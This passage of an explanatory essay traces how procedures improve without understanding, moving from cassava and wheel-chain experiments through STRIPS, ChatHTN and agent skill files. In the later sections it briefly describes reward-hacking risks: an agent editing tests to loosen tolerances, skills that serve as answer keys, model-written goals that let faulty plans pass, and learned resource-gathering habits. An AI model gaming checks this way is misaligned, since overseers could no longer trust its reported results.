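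The two cases also differ in what people knew about the means. Once a wheel had rolled, the student knew what speed its arrangement produced. This is means-end knowledge, though it came from a measurement and did not explain anything. Nobody may ever have known what the last steps of cassava processing achieved.

### Did the students understand more than the test showed?

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), a team in Lyon, thought the test was at fault. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, they repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding rose along with speed. They concluded that people improve technology partly through *technical reasoning*, meaning skills for understanding physical things without having to learn from others.

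The Lyon team suspected that the answer "no difference", which was never correct in the Lille test, had distorted the results. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a post by a member of the team, explains that students may have expected the three answers to be correct about equally often. They would then have chosen "no difference" for about a third of the pairs and got all of those wrong. The team wrote new tests with 24 questions each and left that answer out.

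This flaw probably explains only part of the disagreement. It would have affected the first student in a chain as much as the fifth, so it should have lowered all the scores and shrunk any increase without removing it. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, which supports this. It tested 90 people in Gothenburg with the original ten pairs but without the "no difference" answer. Scores rose only slightly from one generation to the next, and people who built faster wheels did not score higher. The longer tests in Lyon may have been better at detecting a small improvement.

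Högberg and colleagues instead object that participants practise building a wheel, but the test has them compare pictures of two wheels, which is a different skill. In Gothenburg the written theories were more informative. Their quality improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. But everyone after the first person in each chain had also read the previous person's theory, so the theories may have improved partly through copying. A fast wheel could also have helped its builder think of a good theory, rather than the other way round.

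Part of the dispute is about words. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes complains that a later article by Osiurak and two co-authors does not make clear whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about physical things. If it is ordinary reasoning, she argues, their evidence shows only that people in Western cultures today tend to think when they watch or use tools. Her criticism also applies to researchers who say that people merely copy, because they have not explained what happens in the mind of someone who copies.

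Everyone in the dispute accepts that people use both reasoning and copying. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, a reply to an earlier article by Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, Derex and Boyd agree that people reason in complex ways. They object that individuals would need a great deal of time and energy to acquire skills without the abilities that let them learn from others. With cassava, they could also suffer years of illness.

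### What Hadza bow makers know

The students in the wheel experiment had only a few euros at stake, so it is useful to look at people who depend on what they make. The Hadza of northern Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows, and more than 95% of the men own one. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study by Jacob Harris, Brian Wood and Robert Boyd, who was also a co-author of the wheel experiment. Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps.

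The researchers asked each man to predict the effects of small changes to his bow, such as whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow were harder to draw or had more space between the string and the inside of the bow. They then compared the answers with engineering research. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and they seemed to make some design choices out of custom rather than to get the best performance. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and the researchers found no small group of experts who might have done the thinking for everyone else.

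This supports the view that people can maintain a sophisticated technique without fully understanding it, but it also counts against any claim that they understand nothing. Harris says that the two theories need not exclude each other, and that the men were more likely to have causal knowledge of some features of the bows than of others. The interviews may have underestimated what the men know, since someone can feel when a bow is right without being able to answer questions about it. The interviews also don't show how much the inventors of the bow understood.

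### Who is the author of a fast wheel?

No single student designed the wheel at the end of a chain. The fifth student inherited most of it and, on the Lille results, understood the physics no better than the first. By contrast, the people who wrote SHOP2's method library could have explained why they included each method. The wheel shows that a stored procedure can get better at serving an end without any one person having worked out the means.

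The students' intuitions about moving objects had already ruled out many possible designs. Even in Lille, most of their wheels were either evenly balanced or heavier towards the top right, where a good wheel needs its extra weight. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports that Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some role, although Boyd thinks that, on balance, the evidence favours culture.

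The researchers helped participants by building a wheel with adjustable weights, choosing speed as the goal, and measuring it accurately within seconds. A chain of participants could find a better position for a weight, but it could not replace the wheel with a sledge. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that creating a new technology may take reasoning abilities that their task did not require. Cassava cooks had no such help, and the effects of their last processing steps took years to appear. The experiment makes Henrich's account more plausible by showing that the mechanism can work, but selection on slow and uncertain results would need far more time or many more people.

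A technique improved without understanding is vulnerable when circumstances change, just as a bean recipe is without its rationale. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point about both cassava and the wheel. In the first of two experiments by Saral and colleagues, the fastest wheel had weights in positions 5, 3, 1 and 1. In the second, the slowest wheel that still rolled had them in positions 11, 6, 12 and 8. Someone who had inherited only the first arrangement would have started the second task in the wrong place. Knowing why that arrangement was fast would have led them to move the weights outwards, but that alone would not have found the best wheel, because many nearby arrangements do not roll.

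Cassava reached Africa in the 17th century without the Amazonian procedure for detoxifying it. Cyanide poisoning still occurs there occasionally, which the BBC attributes to people taking shortcuts because cultural learning is incomplete. Selection can eventually remove a bad shortcut even if no cook knows about the cyanide, but only after the shortcut has made people ill.

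## Planning programs that write their own methods, from STRIPS to ChatHTN

A planning program's input describes what each action does, so the program can test a new procedure before anyone acts on it, whereas cassava cooks can learn that a shortcut is dangerous only after people have eaten the result. Since the early 1970s, researchers have used these descriptions to build programs that write and store their own procedures.

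### A robot that saved its plans

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described a system for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot had a camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes around seven rooms. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and another, PLANEX, carried them out.

As a classical planner, STRIPS takes a goal formula from a person, such as "a box is in room A", and works backwards. It looks for an action that would help make the goal true, in this case pushing a box through a door, and makes that action's preconditions its next goal. The robot must be in the same room as the box, so STRIPS then looks for a way to get the robot there. It continues until it reaches an action that the robot can take immediately. STRIPS therefore reasons out the means as it plans, guided by the goal formula.

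In 1972 the team extended STRIPS to save its plans for reuse. STRIPS replaced the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes with parameters and stored the plan as a *macro-operator*, a sequence of actions that it could later use as a single action. With parameters, however, a plan for pushing two boxes to different places would also accept the same box twice, and STRIPS would infer that this box ended up in both places. The team therefore let STRIPS infer both final positions only if the two boxes were different.

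### The triangle table

The team stored each macro-operator as a *triangle table*, which shows what every step needs and where it comes from. Suppose the robot is in room A, the box is in room B, and the door between them is closed. STRIPS finds a plan with three steps. Leaving out facts that no step needs, its table looks like this:

| | From the start | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 |
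|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1:** open the door | robot in A, door closed | | | |
| **Step 2:** go through to B | robot in A | door open | | |
| **Step 3:** push the box into A | box in B | door open | robot in B | |
| **Goal** | | | | box in A |

The second column of facts shows that step 1 supplies an open door to both later steps. The robot can start at any step if the world already contains everything that the remaining steps need and do not supply themselves. Let $N(r,c)$ be the facts that row $r$ needs from column $c$, with the start as column 0 and the goal as the last row. The conditions for starting at step $i$ are then

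$$K_i=\bigcup_{r\ge i,\;c<i}N(r,c)$$

Fikes and his co-authors call the block of cells that contains these facts a *kernel*. The example has four:

| Where to start | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, since the task is done | box in A |
| Step 3 | robot in B, box in B, door open |
| Step 2 | robot in A, box in B, door open |
| Step 1 | robot in A, box in B, door closed |

PLANEX works down this list to the first line that is true, takes the corresponding action, and then goes through the list again. If somebody has left the door open, it skips step 1. If the box slips off the bar and stays in room B, the conditions for step 3 still hold, so the robot pushes again. If a person has carried the box into room A, PLANEX stops, unlike a truck following SHOP2's plan.

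The table does not cover every situation, so if someone shuts the door behind the robot, no line is true and STRIPS has to plan again. It usually needs only a few new steps to get back to the saved plan, and here it needs just one, opening the door from the other side. PLANEX can also change the plan's parameters. In one experiment, a box blocked the door between the robot and the room it was heading for, and PLANEX filled in the parameters of the same plan differently to send the robot through a fourth room.

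### Saving the steps and saving the reasons

A list such as "open the door, go through, push the box" is enough to repeat the plan in the same situation. But a user who found the door already open couldn't tell from the list whether the first step had some other purpose. The triangle table records a reason for each step in a form that a program can use. These reasons don't explain why pushing moves a box, but they are enough to work out which steps a new situation requires.

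It also lets STRIPS use part of an old plan. Fikes and colleagues give the example of a saved seven-step plan from which STRIPS needs only two results. Neither result depends on steps 4 and 7, so STRIPS removes those steps. It then removes step 1, which served only step 4, and step 3, which is useless without step 7, leaving a plan of three steps. STRIPS could not have done this with a bare list of steps, because the list would not show which ones were safe to drop.

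A saved macro-operator doesn't include a goal, so a plan that STRIPS made to fetch a box can later be used to get the robot into the next room. Before it starts, PLANEX adds the goal, supplied by whoever set the task, to the last row of the table. STRIPS worked out the means from human-written descriptions of the actions.

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) proposed another way to save reasons. His ideal agent decides again at every moment what to do, by weighing arguments for and against its options, instead of following a plan. Doing this from scratch each time would be very slow. But Agre thought daily life was almost entirely routine, so an agent could record the reasons for each new conclusion and reuse the conclusion when the same reasons applied. He called this *dependency maintenance* and built a program that did it in a simple simulated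 world.

Suppose such a program decides that a truck should leave with a full tank because traffic is unpredictable and fuel is plentiful. On later mornings it can reach the same conclusion with almost no work, as long as both reasons still hold. If the depot starts to ration fuel, the program has to reconsider. A triangle table would be less useful here because it links the full tank to the drive that uses the fuel, and cannot record a consideration such as traffic unless someone has included traffic in the description of the world.

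### When stored rules cost more than they save

Fikes and colleagues tested macro-operators on five problems, chosen so that later ones could draw on plans from earlier ones. The times are in minutes and seconds:

| Problem | Without macro-operators | With macro-operators |
|---|---|---|
| Push two boxes together, then go next door | 3:05 | 3:05 |
| The same with other boxes, starting from next door | 9:42 | 3:54 |
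| Cross a room and go through a closed door | 7:03 | 6:34 |
| Push three boxes together | 14:09 | 4:37 |
| Cross several rooms, then push four boxes into pairs | Not solved | 9:13 |

The savings were large on two problems and small on a third, and STRIPS solved the last problem only by joining two saved plans. In a separate series it built up to a 19-step plan. The team saw that a system that never forgot old plans might be "swamped by an ever-increasing repertoire", so their program deleted any macro-operator that a longer one contained. They also suggested discarding macro-operators that were rarely useful, but did not try it.

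Steven Minton studied this problem in the 1980s. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, presented a program that saved a piece of a plan only if it came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem. Two years later, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the general condition for knowledge that guides a search. Its benefits must outweigh the cost of testing whether it applies. If a rule saves $s$ seconds when it applies, applies in a fraction $p$ of the decisions, and takes $c$ seconds to test each time, it is worth having only if

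$$p\,s>c$$

If a rule takes a hundredth of a second to test and saves two seconds in one decision out of 500, the program uses five seconds of testing for every two it saves. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a later paper on this problem, cites Minton's finding that a program can take longer to solve problems after learning than before. It distinguishes two causes: a single rule may take very long to test, or the program may have too many rules.

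Macro-operators also give the planner more choices at each point. Finkelstein and Markovitch warn in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* that this can severely slow a problem solver down. Suppose a planner has ten actions and needs a plan of six steps. A blind search may have to consider $10^6$, or a million, sequences. Adding ten macro-operators gives it twenty choices at each point. If one of them replaces three of the six steps, the plan takes only four choices, and the search may have to consider $20^4$, or 160,000, sequences. If none of them helps, it may have to consider $20^6$, or 64 million.

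SHOP2's methods avoid this cost because they replace the free choice of actions, whereas macro-operators add to it.

### ChatHTN fills the gaps with a language model

When a method library has no method for a task, a system can call a planner that searches from first principles, then learn a method from its plan. Researchers built such systems before language models were available. In *ChatHTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025) replace the first-principles planner with a language model.

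In their example, a package has to go from one city to another. The library has a method that breaks this into a truck journey, a flight and another truck journey, and it has methods for trucks but none for planes. ChatHTN proceeds as follows:

1. It breaks down the tasks with its own methods, as SHOP2 would, until it reaches the flight. It has no method for this. (It would also go on to the next step if it had methods but they all led to dead ends.)
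2. It sends ChatGPT the task with its preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions, and asks for a breakdown into steps.
3. In a second prompt, it asks ChatGPT to translate its answer into the names of the available actions. The result might be to load the plane, fly it and unload it.
4. It applies these actions to its description of the state. If an action's preconditions do not hold, the attempt fails.
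5. It checks whether the flight's declared effect, that the package is at the second airport, is now true. If not, the attempt fails.
6. It returns to its own methods for the last truck journey.

The check in step 5 is a *verifier task*, a dummy action that changes nothing and has the task's effects as its preconditions. ChatHTN cannot continue past it unless the effects hold. If ChatGPT's steps left out unloading the plane, the package would still be on board and the check would fail. The same check would have caught the programmer's mistake of leaving the unloading step out of SHOP2's delivery method.

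Ordinary HTN tasks do not have declared effects, since the methods alone determine what "deliver the package" means. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues had to add effects, written by people, to tell ChatGPT what each task should achieve. ChatHTN uses these effects twice. In the prompt they guide the model's choice of actions, and in the verifier task they can only reject a bad choice. Different effects would lead to different actions, so they are a component that represents goals, which the haulage firm's library lacked. But each prompt contains only the effects of the task with the gap, so ChatGPT may have to plan the flight without being told where the package is going afterwards.

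### What the soundness theorem covers

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is correct. Muñoz-Avila and his co-authors prove that ChatHTN is sound, where "correct" means that each task's declared effects are true when the plan has finished that task. The proof doesn't depend on how good ChatGPT's answers are, because the planner discards any answer that fails the check.

The theorem does not guarantee that ChatHTN will find a plan whenever one exists. SHOP has no such guarantee either, and ChatGPT adds uncertainty because it gives different answers to the same prompt, even on its least random setting. Some of its answers made the planner loop, so the team had ChatHTN abandon a task if it came up again in the same state.

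The effects do not have to last either. If the next task is to clear the shop's loading bay, the plan may move the package out again and still be sound. The theorem also depends on correct descriptions of actions and effects. "The package is at the shop" does not specify whether the package is intact, or whether the truck used up fuel that other drivers needed. SHOP was disqualified in 2000 despite a similar proof.

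The researchers had written methods that always gave correct plans when used together, and expected to need checks only on ChatGPT's contributions. To their surprise, once a plan included ChatGPT's steps, tasks broken down by their own methods sometimes failed too. Presumably those methods relied on something that the researchers' other methods had always left true and that nobody had written down. ChatHTN now checks the effects after every breakdown, whoever wrote the method.

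The team tested ChatHTN with GPT-4 Turbo on one problem in each of three domains: moving packages, cleaning and tidying a house, and rescuing disaster survivors with a drone. They removed various methods from the library and gave ChatHTN up to five attempts each time. It usually filled the gap on the first attempt with one or two calls to ChatGPT, but it needed four attempts when they removed all the methods for the main package task. When they made the problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed plans, and the checks rejected them. Three problems are enough to illustrate the theorem but give little evidence of how often ChatHTN would succeed elsewhere.

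### Turning a checked answer into a method

ChatHTN does not save ChatGPT's answers. If it has no method for rescuing a survivor, it queries ChatGPT for how to rescue Maria and then queries it again for how to rescue John. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, added a learner that turns each answer into a method as soon as the answer passes the check. The learner replaces the names with parameters and works out the conditions under which the same actions would succeed.

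It finds the conditions by *goal regression*, which means working backwards from the declared effects. For a sequence of $m$ actions, let $g_{m+1}$ be the effects. The facts that must hold before action $i$ are

$$g_i=(g_{i+1}\setminus \text{add}_i)\cup \text{pre}_i$$

In words, the learner crosses off whatever the action supplies and adds whatever it requires. Suppose the drone is already with the survivor, and the declared effect is that the survivor is at the safe haven:

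| Action, from last to first | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| Put the survivor down at the haven | Drone at the haven, survivor on board |
| Fly to the haven | Drone at the survivor's location, survivor on board |
| Pick the survivor up | Drone and survivor at the same location |

The last line gives the method's precondition. The method will work for John, or anyone else, if a drone is there. Both operations appear in the 1972 work on robot plans, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. A recent blog post with the same title reports that they can still produce planning policies that beat the state of the art.

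The published formula leaves out the facts that actions delete, so by itself it would not rule out a case like the box in two places, where two parameters stand for the same thing. ChatHTN still runs its check every time it uses a learned method, so such a mistake should slow planning but not lead to a wrong plan.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested the learner on ten random package problems and ten rescue problems, removing one method from the library at a time. The learner consistently reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT, and ChatHTN solved at least as many problems as it did without the learner. Fewer calls can mean more successes because each call is another chance for a wrong answer. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, five separate answers for five survivors are all right only about 59% of the time, whereas a learned method needs only one right answer. The researchers deleted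 the learned methods after each problem, so the test does not show how well a library would work after growing for months.

Minton's condition is probably easier to meet here than it was in the 1980s. Xu and Muñoz-Avila report that a call to ChatGPT takes several seconds and using a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. Even if using a method took a thousand times longer than that, avoiding one call would save more time than thousands of uses would take.

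The learned methods are also narrow because each is a fixed list of actions. A method learned at a location with two survivors rescues exactly two. A human programmer would write a method that rescues one survivor and then repeats. Without the top-level method, ChatGPT had to produce the whole plan in one go, which meant more than 50 actions for the package problems, and the success rate was low.

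The learner saves the steps and the conditions for starting them, which correspond to the first column of facts in a triangle table, but not which facts each step supplies to later ones. Suppose ChatGPT, asked how to deliver a package, includes taking a spare can of fuel, perhaps because advice to drivers often recommends it. The package still reaches the shop, so the answer passes the check, and every later delivery that uses the method takes a spare can. STRIPS would have found that no later step needed the can and left it out when it reused the plan. Leaving it out would be a mistake if trucks on this route often get stuck in traffic, which neither program's description of the world includes. A habit of gathering spare resources can therefore pass a check on declared effects and enter the library without anyone having decided whether it is good.

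### Learning from small problems first

In *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026) start with no methods. Their newer planner, ChatHTN+, lets the language model break a task into smaller tasks as well as actions, so the methods the planner learns can build on one another. But the model is given only one task at a time, and an answer that achieves that task can prevent a later one from being achieved. For example, it might deliver the first package by sending the only truck to a place the truck cannot leave. ChatHTN+ detects the problem only when it gets stuck, and then has to go back through its choices one by one, often querying the model again at each.

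To avoid this, Xu and Muñoz-Avila have the planner practise on a *curriculum*, an ordered series of exercises. A program generates tiny random problems, and the model solves each one completely and marks which actions accomplish which task. The program simulates the actions using its description of the world and discards the solution if it fails. Otherwise, it turns each task in the solution, together with the state in which the task came up, into an exercise, and orders the exercises from easiest to hardest. For a package going by truck, plane and truck, the planner practises each leg separately before trying the whole delivery.

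ChatHTN+ was tested with and without a curriculum in four domains. These were the familiar package and rescue domains, Factory, which came from a planning competition, and Mystery, which was the package domain with words such as "truck" and "airport" replaced by unrelated ones. The practice problems had 32 to 54 facts in their starting states, and the largest test problems had between 608 and 2,082. Without a curriculum, ChatHTN+ handled the package and rescue problems but failed on medium and large problems in Factory and Mystery because it reached its limit of 30 prompts. With a curriculum, it learned most of the methods it needed beforehand and could prompt the model for the rest.

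Xu and Muñoz-Avila conclude that curricula substantially reduce the model output needed for learning, but this depends on the domain. In the two easier domains, the planner used more output in total with a curriculum than without one, because the practice itself used so much. A curriculum designed by a human expert did better still, and after it the planner did not need to call the model in any test.

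The package and Mystery problems had the same size and structure, but without practice the planner could solve the larger ones only when the words were familiar. This suggests that the model was partly recalling how people move packages, not only reasoning from the actions in the prompt. It could still solve tiny Mystery problems, where recall would have helped much less. If the model did rely partly on recall, some credit for the learned methods belongs to the many people who have written about trucks and planes, much as some credit for SHOP2's methods belongs to hauliers.

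### When a model also writes the goal

A language model can help a planner without writing any methods. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had nine models write code that estimates how much work a partial plan still needs, so that the planner can try the most promising plans first. For a domain with stacks of crates, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code that adds four actions to the estimate for each crate on top of the target crate: lift, load, unload and drop. The estimate expresses means-end knowledge as a number. It must account for the tasks still on the planner's list, because those tasks may be the only specification of an HTN problem's goal.

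Bad code of this kind can slow the search but cannot make the planner accept a wrong plan or rule out a right one. On 180 problems, the planner solved more with a setup the researchers chose in advance than with either of the two standard estimates. When they instead picked the best model for each problem afterwards, it solved as many as PANDA, the leading HTN planner.

Other researchers give the language model a larger role, having it write the planner's input, including goals and the effects of actions. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 papers that do this. It warns that a model which produces only one version may leave out constraints that people care about. Some researchers have several models write candidate descriptions and then compare these with the original text.

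ChatHTN's checks depend on people declaring the right effects. If a model wrote both the effects and the method, a successful check would show only that the two agreed. For example, if the model declared that a package counts as delivered when the truck carrying it is parked at the shop, a method with no unloading step would pass.

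## Skill files written by people and by AI agents

ChatHTN checks a language model's answers against a symbolic description of its world. AI agents that edit spreadsheets or repair software usually have no such description. People instead store procedures for these agents in ordinary language, in packages called *skill files*, or skills. Agents can also write skills, and researchers have compared these with skills written by people on the same tasks.

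### What an agent sees of a skill

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format, and the company made it an open standard two months later. A skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires it to contain one text file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short header and continues with instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. A simple skill for estimating floods might look like this:

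```
name: flood-frequency
description: Estimate the flow a river exceeds once in N years,
             from gauge records.

1. Find the highest flow in each year of the record.
2. Fit a Log-Pearson Type III distribution to those flows.
3. Read off the flow for the number of years you need.
```

When an agent starts up, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, as Anthropic explains. It opens the rest if the description seems to fit its task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical skill's instructions run to about 1,200 tokens, or word fragments, so an agent that loaded fifty skills in full would read about 60,000 tokens before starting work.

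A skill's description serves much the same purpose as the preconditions of a method in HTN planning, a parallel that *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also draws. SHOP2 checks preconditions against a list of facts and gets a definite answer, but an agent has to judge whether an English description fits an English request, and it may overlook a good procedure whose description is vague.

### Skills that people write

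SkillsBench measures how much skills help agents. Its current version has 87 tasks from fields such as software engineering, finance and natural science. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the program that gives the model its tools and loads its skills. Each combination tried every task three times without skills and three times with skills written by people. The instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find them. A test script decided whether each result passed.

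Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. One of the largest gains came on a task that used river records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and only 1 of 54 runs passed. With the skill, which named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and gave the exact commands for fitting it, 37 of 54 passed. The models had presumably come across this distribution in training, but the skill added the knowledge that it is the accepted one for this task.

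The average gain would probably be smaller in everyday use, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality.

Skills also lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drops were four fewer passes in 54 runs, so some may be due to chance, but judging by the logs, a common cause seems to be that the skills gave one correct but laborious procedure and no guidance on when a simpler one would do. Li and colleagues propose that skill writers state in the header where a skill applies and how much work it takes to use, and include a simpler procedure as a fallback.

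### Skills that an agent writes for itself

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could do without human authors. They split the work between two sessions:

1. An agent receives the task and a skill from Anthropic about how to write skills, but none of the human-written skills for the task. It may explore the working environment but must not solve the task directly. It writes one or more skills for a later agent to use.
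2. A fresh agent, running the same model, receives the task and the new skills. It sees none of the first agent's reasoning.

The second agent is in the position of a cook with a recipe card whose author was not supposed to cook the dish. Li and colleagues tried this with three combinations:

| Harness and model | No skill | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
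| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents with self-written skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills, even though the Claude agents had a higher reasoning setting than in the runs without skills. A few runs are missing from the results, but all three gaps would remain even if every missing run counted as a pass. Jiang and colleagues report that an earlier version of SkillsBench found a drop of only 1.3 points, so the amount of harm may depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

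### Why the self-written skills failed

Li and colleagues read the logs of a dozen runs, mostly from tasks with extreme results, and found four problems:

- **Agents often ignored the skills.** In ten of twelve audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never listed, read or mentioned them.
- **Writing took the place of work.** In Claude Code, both sessions shared a single trial. On a task to export a 3D model, the first agent had already produced a correct file, but it left the file in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task. The log ended before it had finished writing the skill.
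- **Some skills were confidently wrong.** One skill for working out the mass of a scanned object asserted that the measurements were in millimetres. The second agent ran its script without question and submitted an answer that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against this very assumption.
- **The clearest success was an answer key.** On a task about repairing a web page, the first agent listed the exact faulty components and the items that the tests would check. This helped the second agent to pass but would be useless on any other page.

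The millimetre example is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres too. The audit also doesn't explain why the combinations with skills written by the Codex and Gemini agents had the largest drops. A skill that nobody opens can't mislead anyone, and these agents wrote their skills beforehand, so the writing didn't use up the second agent's time. Agents may have opened bad skills more often in the unaudited runs. A dozen unusual runs can't show how much each problem contributed.

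The choice of tasks also puts self-written skills at a disadvantage. Tasks got into the benchmark partly because agents did much better with knowledge that people supplied. If a model lacks some of that knowledge, such as which distribution hydrologists use, it can't write it down for the next agent.

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found a similar pattern in investment management tasks, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. Excluding one model that scored zero throughout, the average score out of 1 was 0.366 with no skill, 0.528 with human-written skills and 0.371 with self-written ones. Agents loaded their own skills in about 98% of attempts, so overlooking them can't be the main reason those skills helped so little.

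Bek and colleagues blame overhead and the lack of testing. An agent had only 12 turns to write its skills, reload them and solve the task. It typically used twice as many tokens as an agent with no skill, and it was following instructions that nobody had tested.

The human-written packages also contained working programs, which gave them a further advantage in this test. Choosing among 30 shares can require a table of 900 numbers. A model that copies out the table gets some of the last digits wrong, which is enough to change which portfolio comes out best. A script can read the original table directly. Agents in the no-skill condition had no such programs, so part of the gain from human-written skills came from better software rather than better knowledge of what to do.

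Skills written by a language model can be helpful. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on workplace tasks, giving each model one attempt with the text of a skill already in its prompt, so it couldn't overlook the skill or waste time writing it. Model-written skills often did better than handcrafted ones. GPT 5.4 fully solved 42% of data science tasks without a skill, 47% with a handcrafted skill and 55% with a model-written one. The gains were mostly small, and even the better of the two kinds of skill added only 2.8 points for the average model. But they suggest that a model can write a useful skill by thought alone, at least when the skill covers a general kind of work and its user is certain to read it.

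### Revising a skill after seeing it fail

In October 2026, researchers in Singapore and Hong Kong described a system that lets the author of a skill see what happens when another agent uses it. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, start with a skill that identifies the task but gives only generic advice, such as to inspect the files and check the result. An agent then improves the skill by repeating six steps:

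1. It reads the record of earlier versions, their scores and its past decisions.
2. It has another agent attempt practice tasks with the current skill, and reads the logs to find out what went wrong.
3. It writes one or two new versions. For each, it notes what it observed, what it changed, what it expects to happen and what result would prove it wrong.
4. It submits the new versions for scoring on a fixed set of tasks. It can't edit a version after submitting it.
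5. It sends each version to a reviewer, another agent that has not seen its reasoning. The reviewer rejects versions that make no real change, that agents never open, or that don't work as written.
6. It chooses a version to continue from, or stops. It can create at most four new versions of a skill.

One task was to split a 3D scene into separate files. In the first practice run, all 60 files for individual parts passed, but a file combining several parts had an error of 103, when the test allowed only 0.0002. The agent found that the exporting program had left some parts out of their group and ignored the group's position in the scene. It wrote a script to correct both mistakes and predicted that the error would disappear. It also noted that if the error stayed above the limit, the diagnosis was wrong. The original skill had failed every test trial on this task, and the revised one passed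 all five.

The agent may rewrite any instruction or script in a skill, but Tao and colleagues don't let it change the scoring. If the agent could edit the tests, it might raise the permitted error from 0.0002 to 200. A faulty file would then pass, raising the score without improving the skill. Because the tests are fixed, the agent can raise the score only by changing what the skill's users do.

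The agent can still read the practice tests and even the reference solutions. In the 3D example, it learned which parts belonged together from the program that had generated the correct answers. An agent could therefore fill a skill with answers to the practice tasks, so Tao and colleagues take their final results from different versions of the tasks. The practice versions come from an earlier system, described in *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), that also improves skills through trials.

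The revised skill for the 3D task keeps part of the rationale, explaining that parts end up in the wrong place if a program ignores their group's position. The rest of the diagnosis stays in the system's records. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a service from the software company Zep that separates steps from rationale more strictly. The service writes skills from task attempts with verified outcomes. A human reviewer can see the evidence for each step, but the agent gets only the steps, much as a nuclear plant's operating limits leave out the reasons for them. In the company's own tests, weaker models gained 4.5 to 18.8 points from skills based on a stronger model's attempts. Most of the gain came on tasks the stronger model had already solved, so the tests show that procedures can pass from one model to another, but not that they work on new tasks.

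### Revising the way of revising

The six steps of Skill∞ are themselves in a skill file, which Tao and colleagues call a *meta-skill*. The agent can therefore use the steps to improve the steps. It tries out each new meta-skill $m$ on a set $Q$ of exercises, each of which is to improve one ordinary skill. The meta-skill's score is the average improvement:

$$S(m;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[S(\text{final skill}_q)-S(\text{first skill}_q)\right]$$

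If a meta-skill raised one skill's score from 0 to 0.8 and another's from 0.2 to 0.6, its own score would be 0.6.

The agent used this to correct a weakness in how it chose between versions. Under the original rule, it selected a new version that only tied with the old one if the change addressed a known failure. On the 3D task, it had selected two versions in a row while the same failure continued. The agent rewrote the rule so that a tied version also had to show progress on that failure when another agent used it. The meta-skill's score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. On the main set of tasks, the share of tied versions that the agent selected fell from 83% to 54%.

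Tao and colleagues then compared several ways of getting a skill on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with five trials each. All used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness:

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Self-written during the trial | 42.9% |
| No skill | 45.5% |
| SkillCreator, an automated version of Anthropic's skill for writing skills | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9% |
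| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

Trials with the original meta-skill produced skills about as good as the human-written ones, and the improved meta-skill put Skill∞ ahead. Its overall lead over human authors was about 18 passes in 415 trials, with a lead of 13 passes on just five mathematics tasks. Human-written skills were clearly better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, perhaps because a few practice runs are unlikely to reveal conventions that specialists take for granted.

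Human-written skills and Skill∞ also did well on different tasks. Skill∞ passed 30.5% of trials on 19 tasks that the agent never passed, either alone or with human-written skills. But it passed only 29.2% of trials on a group of tasks that the agent never solved alone but solved at least 40% of the time with human-written skills. Grouping tasks by their results with human-written skills probably exaggerates both differences, because some of those results were luck.

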